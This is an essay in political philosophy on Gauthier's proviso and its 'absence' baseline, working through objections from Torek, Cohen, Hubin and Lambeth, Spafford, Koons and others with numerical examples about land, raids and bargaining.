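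For bodies and crops, Gauthier compared how people fare with how they would fare in the other party's absence, but for land he says the base point is "the system of common use". According to Lehning, the general pattern is that each person must end up with at least as much at each stage as she could expect from the stage before. This principle is reasonable, but it differs from the absence test, and the two give opposite answers on Eve's island.

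### Liberties without rights

Torek's paper *Liberties, Not Rights* applies the absence test strictly and finds that it protects much less than Gauthier thinks. He accepts that you may farm a plot that somebody else would otherwise have farmed. But if you do, she has to use poorer land and is worse off than she would be without you. Torek argues that she may then take enough of your crop to make up her loss, without paying you. This only returns her to where she would have been in your absence, so she isn't bettering herself through you. If you farm badly, she might take the whole crop and still be worse off than she would be without you.

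Gauthier speaks of "the effects of one's labour", but a crop is also the effect of soil and sunlight, which other people could have used. Torek imagines a neighbour who is allergic to corn and wants only the minerals that your corn has drawn from the ground. She seizes the corn, burns it on her own field to enrich the soil, and plants wheat. You are worse off, but she is no better off than if you had never come, since she could then have farmed the richer land herself with much less trouble.

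Under this argument, Eve would lose by fencing her land. If she had never lived on the island, the other four families would have had all 100 acres, yielding 50 units, or 12.5 each. With her there, they have 10.5 each. Each family can therefore take 2 units from her without becoming better off than it would be in her absence. Together they can take 8, which is exactly what her 16 acres yielded under the old methods. She would keep 6, the part that her better farming added, which is less than the 10 she would get by leaving the land in common. The harm rule wouldn't protect her either, since the families need to take the food to avoid being worse off than they would be without her.

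Torek also objects to how Gauthier sets up Eve's case. "Exclusive use" might mean that other people in fact keep off her land, or that they have a duty to keep off. If it means a duty, Gauthier is testing whether a moral duty violates a moral principle, but only actions can violate a principle. He would also be assuming the duty he set out to establish.

If it only means that the other islanders keep off Eve's land, she does nothing wrong, but neither does someone who stops keeping off, whom Torek calls Proudhon after the anarchist who called property theft. Proudhon takes some of Eve's produce and compensates her in full, so she is no worse off than if he had never been there. Other islanders may suffer if her farming becomes less secure, but Proudhon doesn't take advantage of them, because his gains don't come from them. Gauthier might answer that Proudhon should pay Eve's price. That would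 measure whether she is worse off against her secure enjoyment of the land, whereas the proviso compares her position with how she would fare in Proudhon's absence.

Torek concludes that the proviso gives people wide liberties to use things and few rights against interference. They may compete for land and try to keep each other off it. Eventually, each might defend what he is using and leave the rest alone, but only out of prudence, since he would have no moral duty to do so. This sounds a lot like Buchanan's natural distribution, which Gauthier wanted to get away from.

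This reading of the test Gauthier wrote seems right to me only when people compete for something neither of them made.

The fighter can't use it to excuse his raid. He already has the 2 units he would have without the producer, so anything he takes from her is a gain at her expense. Ada's claim to her field is less secure. If Ben could have farmed the land had Ada never lived there, seizing the bare land leaves him no better off than he would be without her, so the absence test alone doesn't return it to her. She would need another ground for her claim, such as having been there first.

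Torek considers supplying that ground by counting interference with someone's ongoing use of land as a kind of aggression. He suggests this on behalf of Nozick, whose theory he thinks has the same gap. But one would then have to say what counts as using a thing and how much of it a person is using. Answers that matched private property as we know it would build the rules of property into the premise.

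### Cohen on what to compare enclosure with

A defender of Gauthier could drop the absence test for land and, as Gauthier himself does, compare what people have now with what they had under common use. Eve's neighbours now have 10.5 instead of 10, so by this comparison they have no complaint. Cohen (1986) attacks this comparison in *Self-Ownership, World-Ownership, and Equality*. He was writing about Nozick, but Lehning argues that Gauthier's reasoning about land is essentially the same.

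Cohen imagines two people, A and B, who live off common land. A encloses so much of it that B can't survive on the rest, then offers B a wage to work on the enclosed land. A organizes the work well, and output rises. B gets at least as much as before, and A gains more than B does. Cohen uses letters for the amounts, and the figures below are example values.

| Arrangement | A gets | B gets |
|---|---|---|
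| Common use continues | 10 | 10 |
| A encloses the land | 16 | 11 |
| B encloses it and organizes as well as A | 11 | 16 |
| B encloses it and organizes better than A | 17 | 13 |
| B encloses it and organizes badly | 10 | 10 |

A's enclosure passes if one compares it only with common use, because B has 11 instead of 10. But if B is as good an organizer as A, B could have enclosed the land and received the 16. The only difference between them is that A moved first. B may even have held back out of consideration for A, in which case A profits from being more ruthless. If B is the better organizer, both would have done better with B in charge, yet A is still allowed to keep B off the land.

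The enclosure would also pass the test if A contributed nothing. Cohen supposes that A encloses the land and then has B work out the division of labour, for the same wage of 11. B accepts because the alternative is starvation, and B now produces the whole improvement. Cohen also notes that these figures leave out the burden on B of working under A's orders, which is an odd omission for a libertarian.

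The comparison with common use seems most plausible when B is a poor organizer, since B could then have done no better by moving first. Even here, Cohen thinks, the comparison depends on an assumption about who originally owned the land. If nobody owned it, A may take it as long as B doesn't lose. If A and B owned it jointly, A needs B's consent, which B could withhold to bargain for a larger part of the gain. Similarly, a co-owner of your house can't wall off a third of it for himself against your will, even if the part he leaves you is worth more than your old share of the whole.

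Gauthier answers that A doesn't take advantage of others merely because they lack "the opportunity that one was the first to seize". He compares appropriation to a race, whose winner doesn't take advantage of the other runners if they all gain by taking part. Lehning finds the comparison inept. He says that if life is a race for land, it is a race between champions and very ordinary runners, and that a fair race would at least start everybody with equal shares of natural resources.

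Lehning also thinks that Gauthier's own reasoning leads to equal shares. Gauthier concedes that if all goods were in fixed supply, nobody could take more than an equal share, and the supply of land is more or less fixed. But his concession only covers a world where all goods are fixed. Eve can grow more food on her limited land, and Gauthier's case for her depends on that extra food. Cohen's objection is harder to answer, because he accepts that there is extra food but disputes A's title to most of it.

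Defenders of private property have since tried to rebuild the proviso. Eric Mack, for instance, has defended Nozick with what he calls a self-ownership proviso. Palomino Flores (2020) argues that Mack's proviso doesn't meet Cohen's criticisms, because a system of collective property could satisfy it too.

Cohen's objection requires us to compare private property with every alternative that it would be arbitrary to leave out, and somebody would always have been better off under one of them. Capitalism therefore fails the test, but Cohen admits that almost certainly every other economic system does too. He concludes that we should stop testing economic systems this way.

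An arbitrator with two farmers and one stretch of land has an easier job, because she can take common use as the baseline and treat the gain from enclosure as part of the surplus to be divided by agreement. A and B would then start from 10 each. Together they can make 27, so an equal split of the surplus gives each of them 13.5. Under Gauthier's derivation, A would keep 16 and B would be left with 11. Lehning proposes something similar for the theory as a whole, with one agreement to settle people's rights and another to divide what they produce. Gauthier resists this because he thinks people can't bargain until what each of them brings is settled. That is a good reason to have a baseline before bargaining begins, but that baseline could be common use and needn't give the land to whoever fenced it first.

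## Checking for cases where the test gives the wrong answer

The absence test also gives wrong answers about bodies and labour, where Gauthier's argument looked safest, so an arbitrator can't explain all the awkward results by the fact that nobody made land. Hubin and Lambeth collected most of the known cases. The test clears some people who are plainly exploiting somebody and condemns others who have done nothing wrong. These errors have different causes, so a repair that works for one case often doesn't help with another.

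### How long the other party is absent

Gauthier doesn't make clear how long the imagined absence lasts, so Hubin and Lambeth try two answers. One is that the absent person never existed. A daughter wouldn't exist without her father, so on this reading a father who sexually abuses his daughter passes the test unless he has made her life worse than no life at all.

If we imagine him absent only for the moment, he fails the test, but so do too many other people. Suppose two people who have often helped each other want the same object, and one of them gets it. The loser would have done better if the winner had been away that day. The winner may also be better off than if the loser had been away, since beating a rival can improve her reputation or make her safer. She then counts as having bettered herself by making the loser worse off, although she only won the object.

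Paul Viminitz, who devised the producer and the fighter, offers a third reading of Gauthier in *Getting the Baseline Right* (2016), which compares how the parties fare with how they would fare if they had never met. This handles the daughter better, because a child can exist without ever meeting her father. It still gives the wrong answer when one party has helped the other in the past. A guardian who houses and feeds a child for ten years and then steals a small inheritance from her may leave her better off than if they had never met.

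The philosopher Jesse Spafford deals with this problem in *You Own Yourself and Nothing Else*. In his example, the wind blows sand into a house and a neighbour cleans it up. A few days later, the same neighbour pours a bucket of sand into the house. If he had never existed, there would be sand in the house anyway, so he seems to have done no harm. Spafford fixes this by imagining that the neighbour never existed but that everything he had previously done for or to the householder still happened by some other means. In that case the house would be clean, so the neighbour is to blame for the mess. The same fix works for parents. They have already given their child the benefit of existing, so she still exists in the comparison, and they can't use her existence to excuse what they do to her later.

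Spafford keeps absence in the test, rejecting the seemingly simpler comparison with what would have happened if the person had not acted, because of cases like the following. Someone carries a woman into a doorway against her will. A fire starts inside, she refuses to move, and a man who can't get past her is badly hurt. She only stood there, so there is no action of hers to subtract, but he would have escaped if she had not existed.

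Spafford's repair is good, and an arbitrator can use it by taking the parties' earlier dealings as given and testing each new act against them. This requires a record of those dealings, which may be long, and a reason why past favours shouldn't count as credit towards a later theft. Spafford's reason is that the comparison is meant to show who is morally responsible for a loss, and he holds that no acceptable moral theory lets people make others worse off when they are responsible for doing so. That is a moral premise, so a contractarian isn't entitled to start from it. But a contractarian might reach the same rule by arguing that a person who treats old favours as a licence to steal makes a poor partner.

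### Wrongdoers who could be replaced

Hubin and Lambeth write that "parasites who protect their hosts from worse parasites do not violate the proviso." Suppose an area has only two slave owners, one horribly cruel and the other worse. If the first had not been there, the second would have owned all of the first's slaves. The first owner profits from his slaves, but he passes the test because they are better off than they would be in his absence.

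An arbitrator will meet this problem when a raider argues that someone else would have taken the goods anyway. The fighter's raid left the producer with 2 units instead of 4. If a harsher raider across the river would have left her with 1, and stayed away only because the fighter was there, the fighter has made her better off by 1 unit.

The same choice arises for rules about acquiring property. In *When ‘Enough and as Good’ is Not Good Enough*, Spafford (2023) follows the philosopher Daniel Attas in listing five things that any rule against leaving others worse off has to specify. One is whether to compare the result of a person claiming a resource with what would happen if nobody claimed it or if somebody else did.

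One repair is to assume that the second slave owner would have obeyed the proviso. If the first owner had not been there, the second would in fact have taken the slaves, leaving them worse off than if neither man had been there. The proviso forbids this, so the comparison assumes that he would not have taken them. The slaves would then have been free, and the first owner fails the test.

Spafford uses this argument for claims to property, but he concedes that his comparison still gives the wrong answer about replaceable wrongdoers in general. The argument is easier to make for property because a claim that breaks the proviso never becomes valid. A slave owner who breaks it still has his slaves, so the repair requires us to imagine him behaving better than he would have.

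This has an unwelcome result for people who sell protection. Suppose the producer has 4 units and pays a watchman 1 to keep off a raider who would have cost her 2. She ends up with 3. The watchman passes the ordinary test, because she would have had 2 without him. But if we assume that the raider obeys the rule, she would have had 4 without the watchman, so he has profited while leaving her worse off. We could exempt him because she agreed to pay, but people also agree to pay extortionists. To tell the two apart, we need to know what she was entitled to before anyone made her an offer, which the proviso was supposed to settle.

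### Harm out of proportion

The harm rule's exception for necessity obliges people to do as little harm as they can, but Gauthier sets no limit on how much harm that may be. If the fighter can avoid dropping from 2 units to 1.9 only by burning all 4 of the producer's units, he may burn them. The advantage rule doesn't stop him either, because he ends up with what he would have had without her.

Some exception for necessity is hard to avoid. Torek mentions people trapped where the air is running out. Each shortens the others' lives by breathing, but few of us would say that any of them must stop. Hubin and Lambeth think an adequate proviso would include some kind of proportionality requirement for such situations, though they don't try to write one. It would presumably permit the breathing and forbid the fire.

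It would be a larger change than it sounds, because Gauthier ranks avoiding a loss to oneself first, avoiding a loss to others second, and gaining as much as one can third. No amount of progress on a lower aim can make up for any setback on a higher one. This is why the fighter may burn 4 units to save a tenth of one. He must also give up even an enormous gain if it would leave the producer slightly worse off and he has no way to compensate her.

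A proportionality clause would replace the ranking with a rate of exchange between one person's losses and another's. The absence test needs no common scale for different people's welfare, because it compares each person only with herself, but the clause would need one. That may not be a great obstacle when the losses are all in food or money. Even then, somebody would have to decide how many units of one person's loss justify avoiding one unit of another's. Measurement can't settle that rate, and the parties can't settle it by bargaining because the proviso has to be in place before they bargain, so it would have to be a moral premise.

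The test's result can also depend on facts that seem unrelated to exploitation. In a case adapted from one of Gauthier's, a strong man and a weak man are stranded on an island that grows 10 units of fruit. The strong man takes all of it, then beats the weak man until he tends a garden that yields another 5, which the strong man also takes. If the island would have grown 10 units with only the strong man on it, he now has 5 more than he would have had alone, so the beatings fail the test.

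Now suppose that the island would have grown 20 units for one person, because its plants suffer when two people live there. The strong man treats the weak man exactly as he did before, and has 15 units instead of 20. Yet he passes under the advantage rule, because he is no better off than he would be without the weak man. He also passes under the harm rule, since he can plead that he is only limiting his loss. The requirement to do as little harm as possible doesn't help the weak man, because the strong man needs every unit he can extract to get closer to 20.

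The weak man could make the same argument. If he would also have had 20 units alone, he may take all the fruit back, by force if he can. The test then permits both men to fight over the fruit and gives an arbitrator no baseline, as also happened with the two musicians.

She could avoid this problem by imagining the weak man gone but leaving the island as it is. She would then compare the strong man's outcome with 10 units, and the forced labour would fail the test. But she would have to decide which effects of a person's presence to leave in place. It seems fair to disregard the crowding, since the weak man did nothing except be there. The case of the producer, whose flocks drove off the fighter's game, is less clear. The producer may not have meant to harm the fighter, but he has a better case for compensation than the strong man does. Separating the two cases requires a view about which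 losses people are responsible for.

### Wrongs already committed

The test doesn't account for what the losing party did earlier. Hubin and Lambeth imagine that you are a bounty hunter and someone I have injured hires you to bring me back for punishment. Your fee is more than your costs, so you are better off than you would have been in my absence. I am worse off than I would have been in your absence, because nobody else would have found me. You have therefore violated the proviso, even though what you did seems perfectly permissible.

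The person I injured may violate it too. Punishing me might deter other people who would have harmed her, which could leave her better off than if I had never existed.

Simple restitution passes the test. If the producer takes back the 2 units she lost in the raid, she only returns to the 4 she would have had without the fighter. But if she also takes a fine, she has more than 4 and he has less than the 2 he would have had without her, so she fails. If she pays someone to recover her stores, her helper fails for the same reason as the bounty hunter.

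Hubin and Lambeth repair the proviso by treating it as part of an ideal theory of justice, an account of what justice requires when everyone complies with it. Such a world has nobody to hunt or punish. They assume that Gauthier intends this, and it fits his purpose, since his bargain starts from a hypothetical situation in which nobody has preyed on anybody. But the proviso can then no longer govern how people behave in an actual state of nature, or support a right to punish.

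This is a serious limitation for an arbitrator, because people usually call on her after somebody has broken the rule. She can still use the proviso to work out what Ada and Ben would have had without the seizure, but she will need some other rule to decide whether Ada may break down Ben's fence to get her field back, and whether Ben owes her anything beyond the field and its harvests.

Ideal conditions also do nothing for the remaining counterexamples, in which there is no earlier wrong to respond to.

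### Welfare as getting what one prefers

Hubin and Lambeth use an imagined case to show that someone can use another person's body without interfering with her own use of it. Dr. Demento has discovered a drug that puts people into a trance for eight hours and leaves them so refreshed that they need no sleep. At night he makes them work in his laboratory, sexually abuses them, and sells recordings of the abuse abroad. They never find out, their health doesn't suffer, and their days go on as before. If people are worse off only when their experience of their lives gets worse, Demento has not worsened anyone's situation.

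Gauthier has a reply to this, because he measures welfare by how far a person's preferences are satisfied, and people have preferences about things they will never experience. Demento's victims presumably prefer that nobody use their bodies this way, so Demento leaves them worse off than they would be without him and fails the test.

The reply works for Demento, but it makes the test's result depend on whatever people happen to want. Hubin and Lambeth's next character, a father called Manny, would never benefit himself by leaving his children's preferences less satisfied. Instead, he stunts their intellectual and social development and uses psychological and neurological techniques to make them want nothing except to serve him. They get more of what they want with him than they would without him, so he passes the test even though he spends his life waited on by willing slaves.

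The proviso can also let one person's preferences restrict another who should be free to ignore them. Ellen is thinking of taking up bodybuilding. Her partner Todd objects so possessively that she leaves him. When she hears that he still hates the idea, she becomes keener to train because she would enjoy spiting him. Todd has since left on an interstellar probe and will never hear what she decides. If she trains, she still breaks the proviso by exercising her own body, because she satisfies a preference of hers by frustrating one of his.

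We could get the right answer for Ellen by ignoring preferences about things that never affect a person's life. That would exclude Todd's objection, but also the objections of Demento's victims, who are just as unaware of what is happening. We could get the right answer for Manny by ignoring preferences that somebody else has manipulated. But all parents shape what their children want, and we can't say when shaping becomes manipulation without a standard for how parents should treat children.

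Another option is to measure something other than welfare. Spafford discusses Bas van der Vossen's proposal, made for rules about acquiring property, to measure how far people are subjected to others. A person is subjected with respect to a right to the extent that her ability to exercise it depends on other people's choices. This would give a much better description of what is wrong with Demento and Manny. But we would need to know what people's rights are before we could use this measure, and Gauthier wanted to derive those rights from the test.

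### A farmer who must pay to use his own skill

The last of Hubin and Lambeth's main cases involves ordinary rivalry. Old McDonald has farmed one end of a valley successfully for some time. Young McDougal moves into the other end and farms badly. Both men are competitive, so each would most like to be the better of two farmers, would next prefer to have the valley to himself, and would least like to be the worse of the two.

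McDonald's success now violates the proviso, because he enjoys it more than he would without McDougal to outdo, and McDougal is worse off than he would be without McDonald. But Hubin and Lambeth think McDonald is obviously entitled to farm as well as he can, and that he isn't taking advantage of anyone.

The mistake carries over into the terms of any later agreement. They give no figures, but the ones below fit their description. Each figure counts a man's pride as well as his crops.

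| Situation | McDonald | McDougal |
|---|---|---|
| Each alone in the valley | 10 | 8 |
| Both present, McDonald farms as well as he can | 13 | 6 |
| Both present, McDonald holds back to comply with the proviso | 8 | 8 |
| Both present, after a bargain that lets McDonald farm freely | 9.5 | 9.5 |

Under the proviso, McDonald has to hold back, so the baselines are 8 and 8. If McDougal releases him from this restriction, the two men have 19 between them, and an equal split of the surplus gives each 9.5. McDonald therefore pays McDougal 3.5 for permission to use his own skill. He does better than he would by holding back, but worse than if McDougal had never come to the valley. McDougal ends up with more than he could have made alone, and his bargaining power comes entirely from his dislike of losing.

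The result is less extreme if McDonald can reduce his effort gradually instead of choosing between full effort and a large cut. He would then only need to come down to 10, which is what he would have had alone. He would finish above 10 but would still have to pay McDougal something.

Some people would accept the payment. The economist Robert Frank has argued that the better-off owe the worse-off a transfer because the worse-off give them somebody to feel superior to. Hubin and Lambeth answer with a case of two castaways who live on separate, well-supplied islands and never learn that the other exists. One is energetic and the other is lazy, and each cares about doing better than anyone else. By working hard, the energetic castaway still satisfies his own preference and frustrates the lazy one's, so he violates the proviso, though Hubin and Lambeth admit that he would have an excuse. Gauthier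 says that when castaways each live off their own islands, the outcome can't be unjust.

The philosopher Jan Narveson defended Gauthier in 1988 by appealing to Gauthier's assumption that the parties take no interest in one another's interests. If we take pride out of the farmers' figures, McDonald has 10 and McDougal has 8 whether or not the other is there, so neither owes the other anything.

It isn't clear that the assumption removes the right preferences. Hubin (1991), in *Non-tuism*, doubts that Gauthier meant more by it than indifference to how far other people's preferences are satisfied. McDonald could be indifferent to that and still want to grow more than his neighbour, because his wish is about crops. Hubin also rejects Narveson's apparent view that such preferences must be excluded because they leave no room for mutual gain. Two people might each want both a larger income and more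 degrees than the other, but if one cares more about income and the other about degrees, they can still strike a bargain.

A broader assumption would remove all such rivalry, but Hubin and Lambeth object that it would also remove things that any self-interested person has reason to want. Someone who cares only about his own gain should still care whether he is richer or stronger than the people he deals with, because either advantage improves his chances of gaining more. They also doubt that actual people have any reason to keep a bargain made by imaginary people who feel no rivalry. Gauthier had made much the same complaint about theories that derive moral principles from choices in special circumstances. In 1988 Gauthier tentatively suggested a smaller role for the assumption, but Hubin thinks he should have dropped it.

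Dimock (1999), in *Defending Non-Tuism*, supports a version of the restriction on grounds a contractarian can accept. She argues that people would be better off if they kept their concern for one another's preferences out of the bargain, but she doesn't claim they would be better off without that concern. If she is right, self-interest supports the restriction and no moral premise is needed. Extending it to rivalry would be harder. McDougal gets 9.5 if his rivalry counts and 6 if it doesn't, so he would agree to exclude it only if he expected the exclusion to gain him at least 3.5 in his other dealings.

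### Rights fixed beforehand

Hubin and Lambeth think it is a major attraction of Gauthier's theory that the bargain begins where nobody has violated anyone's rights, and they don't conclude that he should give up this starting point. They object that we can't use the proviso to work out what those rights are. They argue that we sometimes have a right to benefit ourselves in ways that leave others worse off, and that such a right limits the proviso just as it limits the pursuit of the general welfare.

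This suggests fixing a list of rights first. If people have a right to decide what happens to their bodies, Demento and the slave owner are in the wrong, regardless of what their victims know or would otherwise have suffered. Ellen may train, McDonald may farm, and the strong man may not force anyone to garden, no matter how much fruit the island would have grown for him alone. Manny's case requires another right that protects children while they are still forming their preferences.

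A list like this handles more of the counterexamples than any other repair, but it also does the most damage to Gauthier's theory. Lehning observes that assumptions about rights are "of course, moral assumptions", and the proviso was supposed to produce these rights without relying on any. Limiting the proviso to ideal conditions, or to people without rivalry, adds no such moral premise, but both restrictions exclude many of the disputes in which people want a baseline.

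Unlike Gauthier, an arbitrator doesn't have to derive the rights she uses. If both parties already accept that people own their labour, she can condemn the fighter's raid without imagining anyone absent. She would still need the comparison to work out how much the producer lost.

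## Judging the objection that the baseline is arbitrary

An arbitrator could avoid most of these puzzles by using a list of rights fixed beforehand, but anyone who did badly under it could ask why the arbitrator chose that list. People can ask the same about Gauthier's baseline. Those who call it arbitrary may mean that another baseline would have worked as well, that it rewards some natural gifts and ignores others, or that nobody can tell who is "worse off" without already having picked a baseline.

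### Two standards that would both work

Koons (1994), in *Gauthier and the Rationality of Justice*, treats choosing a standard of fairness as a coordination problem, in which people need to make matching choices but disagree about which match is best. He imagines two people who each cooperate only with someone who uses the same standard. Each cell below lists the first person's payoff first.

| | Second person uses standard 1 | Second person uses standard 2 |
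|---|---|---|
| First person uses standard 1 | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| First person uses standard 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

When both use the same standard, whether 1 or 2, neither gains by switching alone, because the one who switches drops to 0. Each therefore has a self-interested reason to match the other, but that reason doesn't determine which standard they should use.

The producer and the fighter are in much the same position. The absence baseline gives them 6 and 4, and the conflict baseline gives them 4.75 and 5.25. Without a deal, the producer would have at most 4 and the fighter at most 2.5, so either baseline leaves both better off.

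Koons thinks people often solve such problems by looking for an option that stands out. Following the economist Thomas Schelling, he notes that two people who meant to meet in New York but forgot to set a place and time would probably try an obvious choice, such as Times Square at noon. Precedent can also make an option stand out. In an example from Hume, rowers find a rhythm by trial and error and then keep to it. Koons expects a society to keep its established idea of fairness in the same way, "no matter how arbitrary it may appear".

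His figures also show how strong a precedent has to be to make someone use the standard he likes less. Suppose the second person, who prefers standard 2, thinks that the first will use standard 1 with probability *p*. His expected payoff is 2*p* from using standard 1 and 3(1 − *p*) from using standard 2, so he should use standard 1 once *p* exceeds 0.6.

This partly answers the charge. There may be no deep reason to drive on the left, but someone who does so because everyone else does isn't choosing arbitrarily. If the people around Ada and Ben already refuse to count stolen fields, an arbitrator has a good reason to refuse too. But in a district where raiders had always kept what they took, she would have just as good a reason to count the field. Gauthier wants a baseline that rational people anywhere would accept, so he can't rely on precedent to justify it.

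Koons also expects a workable standard to be simple enough to apply with limited information and stable enough that nobody who keeps agreements has a reason to leave. Simplicity doesn't favour the absence baseline, since counting present holdings or dividing everything equally is easier.

Stability depends on what happens to people who leave. If the two would go back to raiding and guarding, then under the absence baseline staying is worth 4 to the producer but only 1.5 to the fighter, so he is more likely to leave. Under the conflict baseline, staying is worth 2.75 to each. This is roughly why Koons prefers a conflict baseline, though he would calculate it hypothetically so that nobody has to arm. If leaving meant living apart in peace, the absence baseline would be more stable, because staying would then be worth 2 to each.

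### More than two parties

The choice of baseline may matter less than these two-person examples suggest. Koons imagines a strong but unproductive person who lives with two weaker, productive ones. A baseline without coercion would give him 2 and them 3 each, while a conflict baseline would give him 3 and them 1 each. If the other two join forces and shut him out, he gets 0 and they get 2 each. They would therefore reject the conflict baseline.

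Koons doesn't think this vindicates the proviso. The strong person is restrained by the fact that nobody can demand so much that the others would do better without him. In a large group, this limit may leave little to bargain over. If the hundredth member adds 3 units to what the other ninety-nine could make, he can't get more than 3 from them, whatever he might have won in a fight. Koons argues that each new member of a growing group adds less than the last, until everyone can have close to what they add and the baseline hardly affects the outcome. This assumes that the others can exclude a dangerous member, which may be hard in practice.

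The baseline also depends on who counts as one party. In another of Koons's examples, three people each get nothing alone, but the first two can get 1 each by cooperating without the third. If all three bargain separately, Gauthier's rule gives each of them 2. If the first two form a bloc before the talks, their baselines rise from 0 to 1 without any predation, and the same rule gives them 3 each and the third person 1.5. An arbitrator dealing with two brothers and their neighbour would have to decide whether she had two parties or three. The absence test can't settle that, because she has to know who the parties are before she can imagine one of them gone.

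### Skill at farming and skill at fighting

Viminitz asks why skill at production should count towards the baseline when skill at fighting doesn't.

In passages that Lehning quotes, Gauthier answers that people's natural capacities determine what they would get in solitude. He doesn't see how a principle could be impartial about the benefits of interaction without considering how people would fare apart from it, and he calls this starting point "in no way arbitrary".

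On this view, the test concerns how people use their talents and doesn't rank the talents themselves. The fighter's strength counts in full when he hunts, and helps explain why his baseline is 2, but it stops counting when his gain depends on taking something from the producer. If she used her knowledge of plants to poison his game and then sold him food, her profit wouldn't count either.

This is a good answer to the suspicion that Gauthier simply likes farmers better than warriors. But it assumes that solitude is the right comparison, and solitude has the odd effect of also removing the advantage of some talents that nobody would call predatory. In a comment that Lehning reports, Cohen gives the example of the ice-hockey player Wayne Gretzky. If people lived in isolation, nobody would watch Gretzky play, and he would live by picking fruit, as Cohen would.

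Gretzky's talent therefore adds nothing to his baseline. Suppose he and a spectator would each pick 4 units of fruit alone, and an arrangement in which he plays and the spectator pays is worth 20 to them together. An equal split gives each of them 10, so he earns no more than the spectator. Cohen argues that paying people for what they contribute to society would give the talented far more than ensuring they are no worse off than they would be alone. The absence baseline rewards only talents that are useful to a person living alone, so it may disappoint someone who likes it for rewarding talent.

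Gauthier stipulates that an ideally rational self represents each person in the bargaining, so nobody gains by being better at it. Lehning finds this ad hoc, since people bring their other mental and physical inequalities to the bargain. Gauthier told him in conversation that he distinguishes productive endowments from skills such as bargaining. The absence test supports part of this distinction, because bargaining skill is worth nothing to someone living alone and so can't raise their baseline. But the test gives no reason why a skilled bargainer shouldn't get more of the surplus.

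Torek's complaint about goods falling from the sky is about luck, and here the absence test supports the critic. If six loaves land on Ada and four on Ben, each would have found all ten if the other had been absent, so the test protects neither person's share, just as it doesn't protect bare land.

### Control without ownership

Viminitz holds that people who bargain need only facts about who controls what, not about who is entitled to it. A family can agree on a ransom with a kidnapper without thinking that he owns the hostage. Viminitz adds that if ownership comes from agreement, requiring the parties to own what they bargain with starts a regress, because each agreement would need an earlier one to establish what its parties owned.

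This is a real difficulty for anyone who thinks all ownership comes from agreement. Gauthier avoids it by deriving the first rights from the proviso, but he then has to justify the proviso without appealing to a bargain.

Control doesn't pick out a single baseline. It could mean what the parties hold before a raid, what they hold after one, or what the fighter has the power to do, and the producer would end up with 6, 4.75 or 4.5 respectively. Anyone who wants to replace the proviso with facts about control has to say which facts, and why.

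Narveson responds to the regress differently. In 2016 he defended the proviso as the constraint that everyone would agree to, not one that precedes agreement. In 1989 he wrote, in a remark Lehning quotes, that people can't help wanting their natural endowment respected "if one wants anything at all", which suggests why he expects them to agree. The fighter needs his own body and abilities to get whatever he is after.

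That gives the fighter a reason to want his own body respected, but not yet a reason to respect the producer's stores. He would gain half a unit by raiding them, so he wouldn't agree to peace unless she paid him at least that much. He might accept the proviso as part of a larger deal, but he would still rather cooperate from the conflict baseline.

Narveson's defence therefore assumes that nobody can hold out for a rival rule, or that everyone would do worse under the rivals. That assumption is most plausible when people are roughly equal in strength, because each could then lose about as much from other people's raids as he could gain from his own. Where one side is much stronger, the parties again face Koons's coordination problem, in which each prefers a different standard.

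### Whether unequal talents should count at all

Egalitarians raise the opposite objection. They ask why the producer should profit from her talent for farming if the fighter can't profit from his talent for violence. Rawls saw no more reason to let natural assets determine people's incomes than to let historical and social fortune determine them. Gauthier agrees that nobody deserves her natural capacities, but he doesn't think anything follows from this. In 1974 he wrote that natural inequalities neither accord with desert nor are contrary to it. He also accuses Rawls of demanding free rides for the less talented.

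The legal scholar Anthony Kronman, whose analysis Lehning uses, thinks that arguments like Gauthier's confuse possession with ownership. The producer plainly possesses her skill, but the dispute is over whether she has a right to everything she can earn with it. Egalitarians also don't need to force her to farm. Rawls rejected compelling talented people to work for others, and wanted to share the benefit of having people with different talents.

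Cohen would share some disadvantages and not others, depending on whether the person could have avoided them or could overcome them now. The fighter has no claim to compensation if he makes only 2 because he sleeps until noon, but he does have one if nothing he could have done would have made him more productive. Lehning thinks that the inequalities Gauthier allows into the bargain are mostly of this second kind. For those reluctant to equalize the baselines, he suggests correcting the outcome afterwards, so that the talented receive some, but not full, compensation for the use of their abilities.

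Egalitarians also object that nobody knows what people would have in isolation. Rawls thinks the comparison with isolation has no significance, because people enter an existing society and acquire their claims within it. The political philosopher Brian Barry doesn't see "the faintest chance" of working out how each person would fare without any social cooperation. This is a serious problem for a social contract covering a whole country, but it matters much less for Ada and Ben, who can look up what each farm earned before anyone proposed pooling them.

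Gauthier doesn't always take people's existing abilities as given. If a society encourages men to develop capacities that it represses in women, he regards the resulting inequality as unfair. He thinks benefits should reflect what each person would have contributed with similar opportunities and encouragement.

This concession could change a baseline considerably. Suppose the fighter would also have made 4 alone if he had been taught to farm, as the producer was. An arbitrator who corrected for this would set both baselines at 4. If the two still make 10 together, an equal split of the surplus gives them 5 each, which is what the egalitarian wanted. Gauthier can resist this result only where the difference between people is natural, and an arbitrator will often be unable to tell whether it is.

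### Gauthier's argument from impartiality

Gauthier also argues that the proviso meets a standard of impartiality, which is his most direct reply to the charge that it is arbitrary. He imagines an ideal actor who knows that she is a particular person with particular abilities, but not which person. She can't tailor principles to her own abilities, but he thinks she can still choose principles that let abilities make a difference, because she knows that she has some.

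The ideal actor chooses to interact only when she expects to benefit, so she wants to avoid unwanted dealings and have as many chances of useful ones as possible. She therefore chooses a general freedom for people to pursue their own interests, provided that others remain free to deal with them or not. That freedom would have little value if people could harm one another at will, so she forbids anyone to benefit by making somebody else worse off.

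Gauthier places the proviso at "the intersection between individual liberty and mutual benefit". In his view, it is the weakest constraint that makes interaction mutually beneficial as far as possible, and the strongest that is compatible with each person's freedom to advance his own interests.

The ideal actor's ignorance supports this argument less than one might expect. Suppose she thinks she is equally likely to be the producer or the fighter. She can then expect 5 on average under the absence baseline, the conflict baseline or an equal division, because the two shares add up to 10 in each case. If she is cautious and compares only the worse outcome of each, she should like the absence baseline least, because it could leave her with only 4.

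Gauthier wouldn't let her reason this way, because she isn't supposed to gamble on who she will turn out to be. She represents everyone, and each person should be able to identify with her choice. But the fighter could identify with her choosing the conflict baseline as easily as the producer could identify with her choosing the absence baseline.

Gauthier rules out the conflict baseline with a further premise, that people should measure their gains and losses against how they would fare without each other. He includes this premise in the principle that his ideal actor chooses. He also assumes that we can describe individuals, with their talents and preferences, independently of the society they live in. Lehning concludes that Gauthier largely assumes what he sets out to prove.

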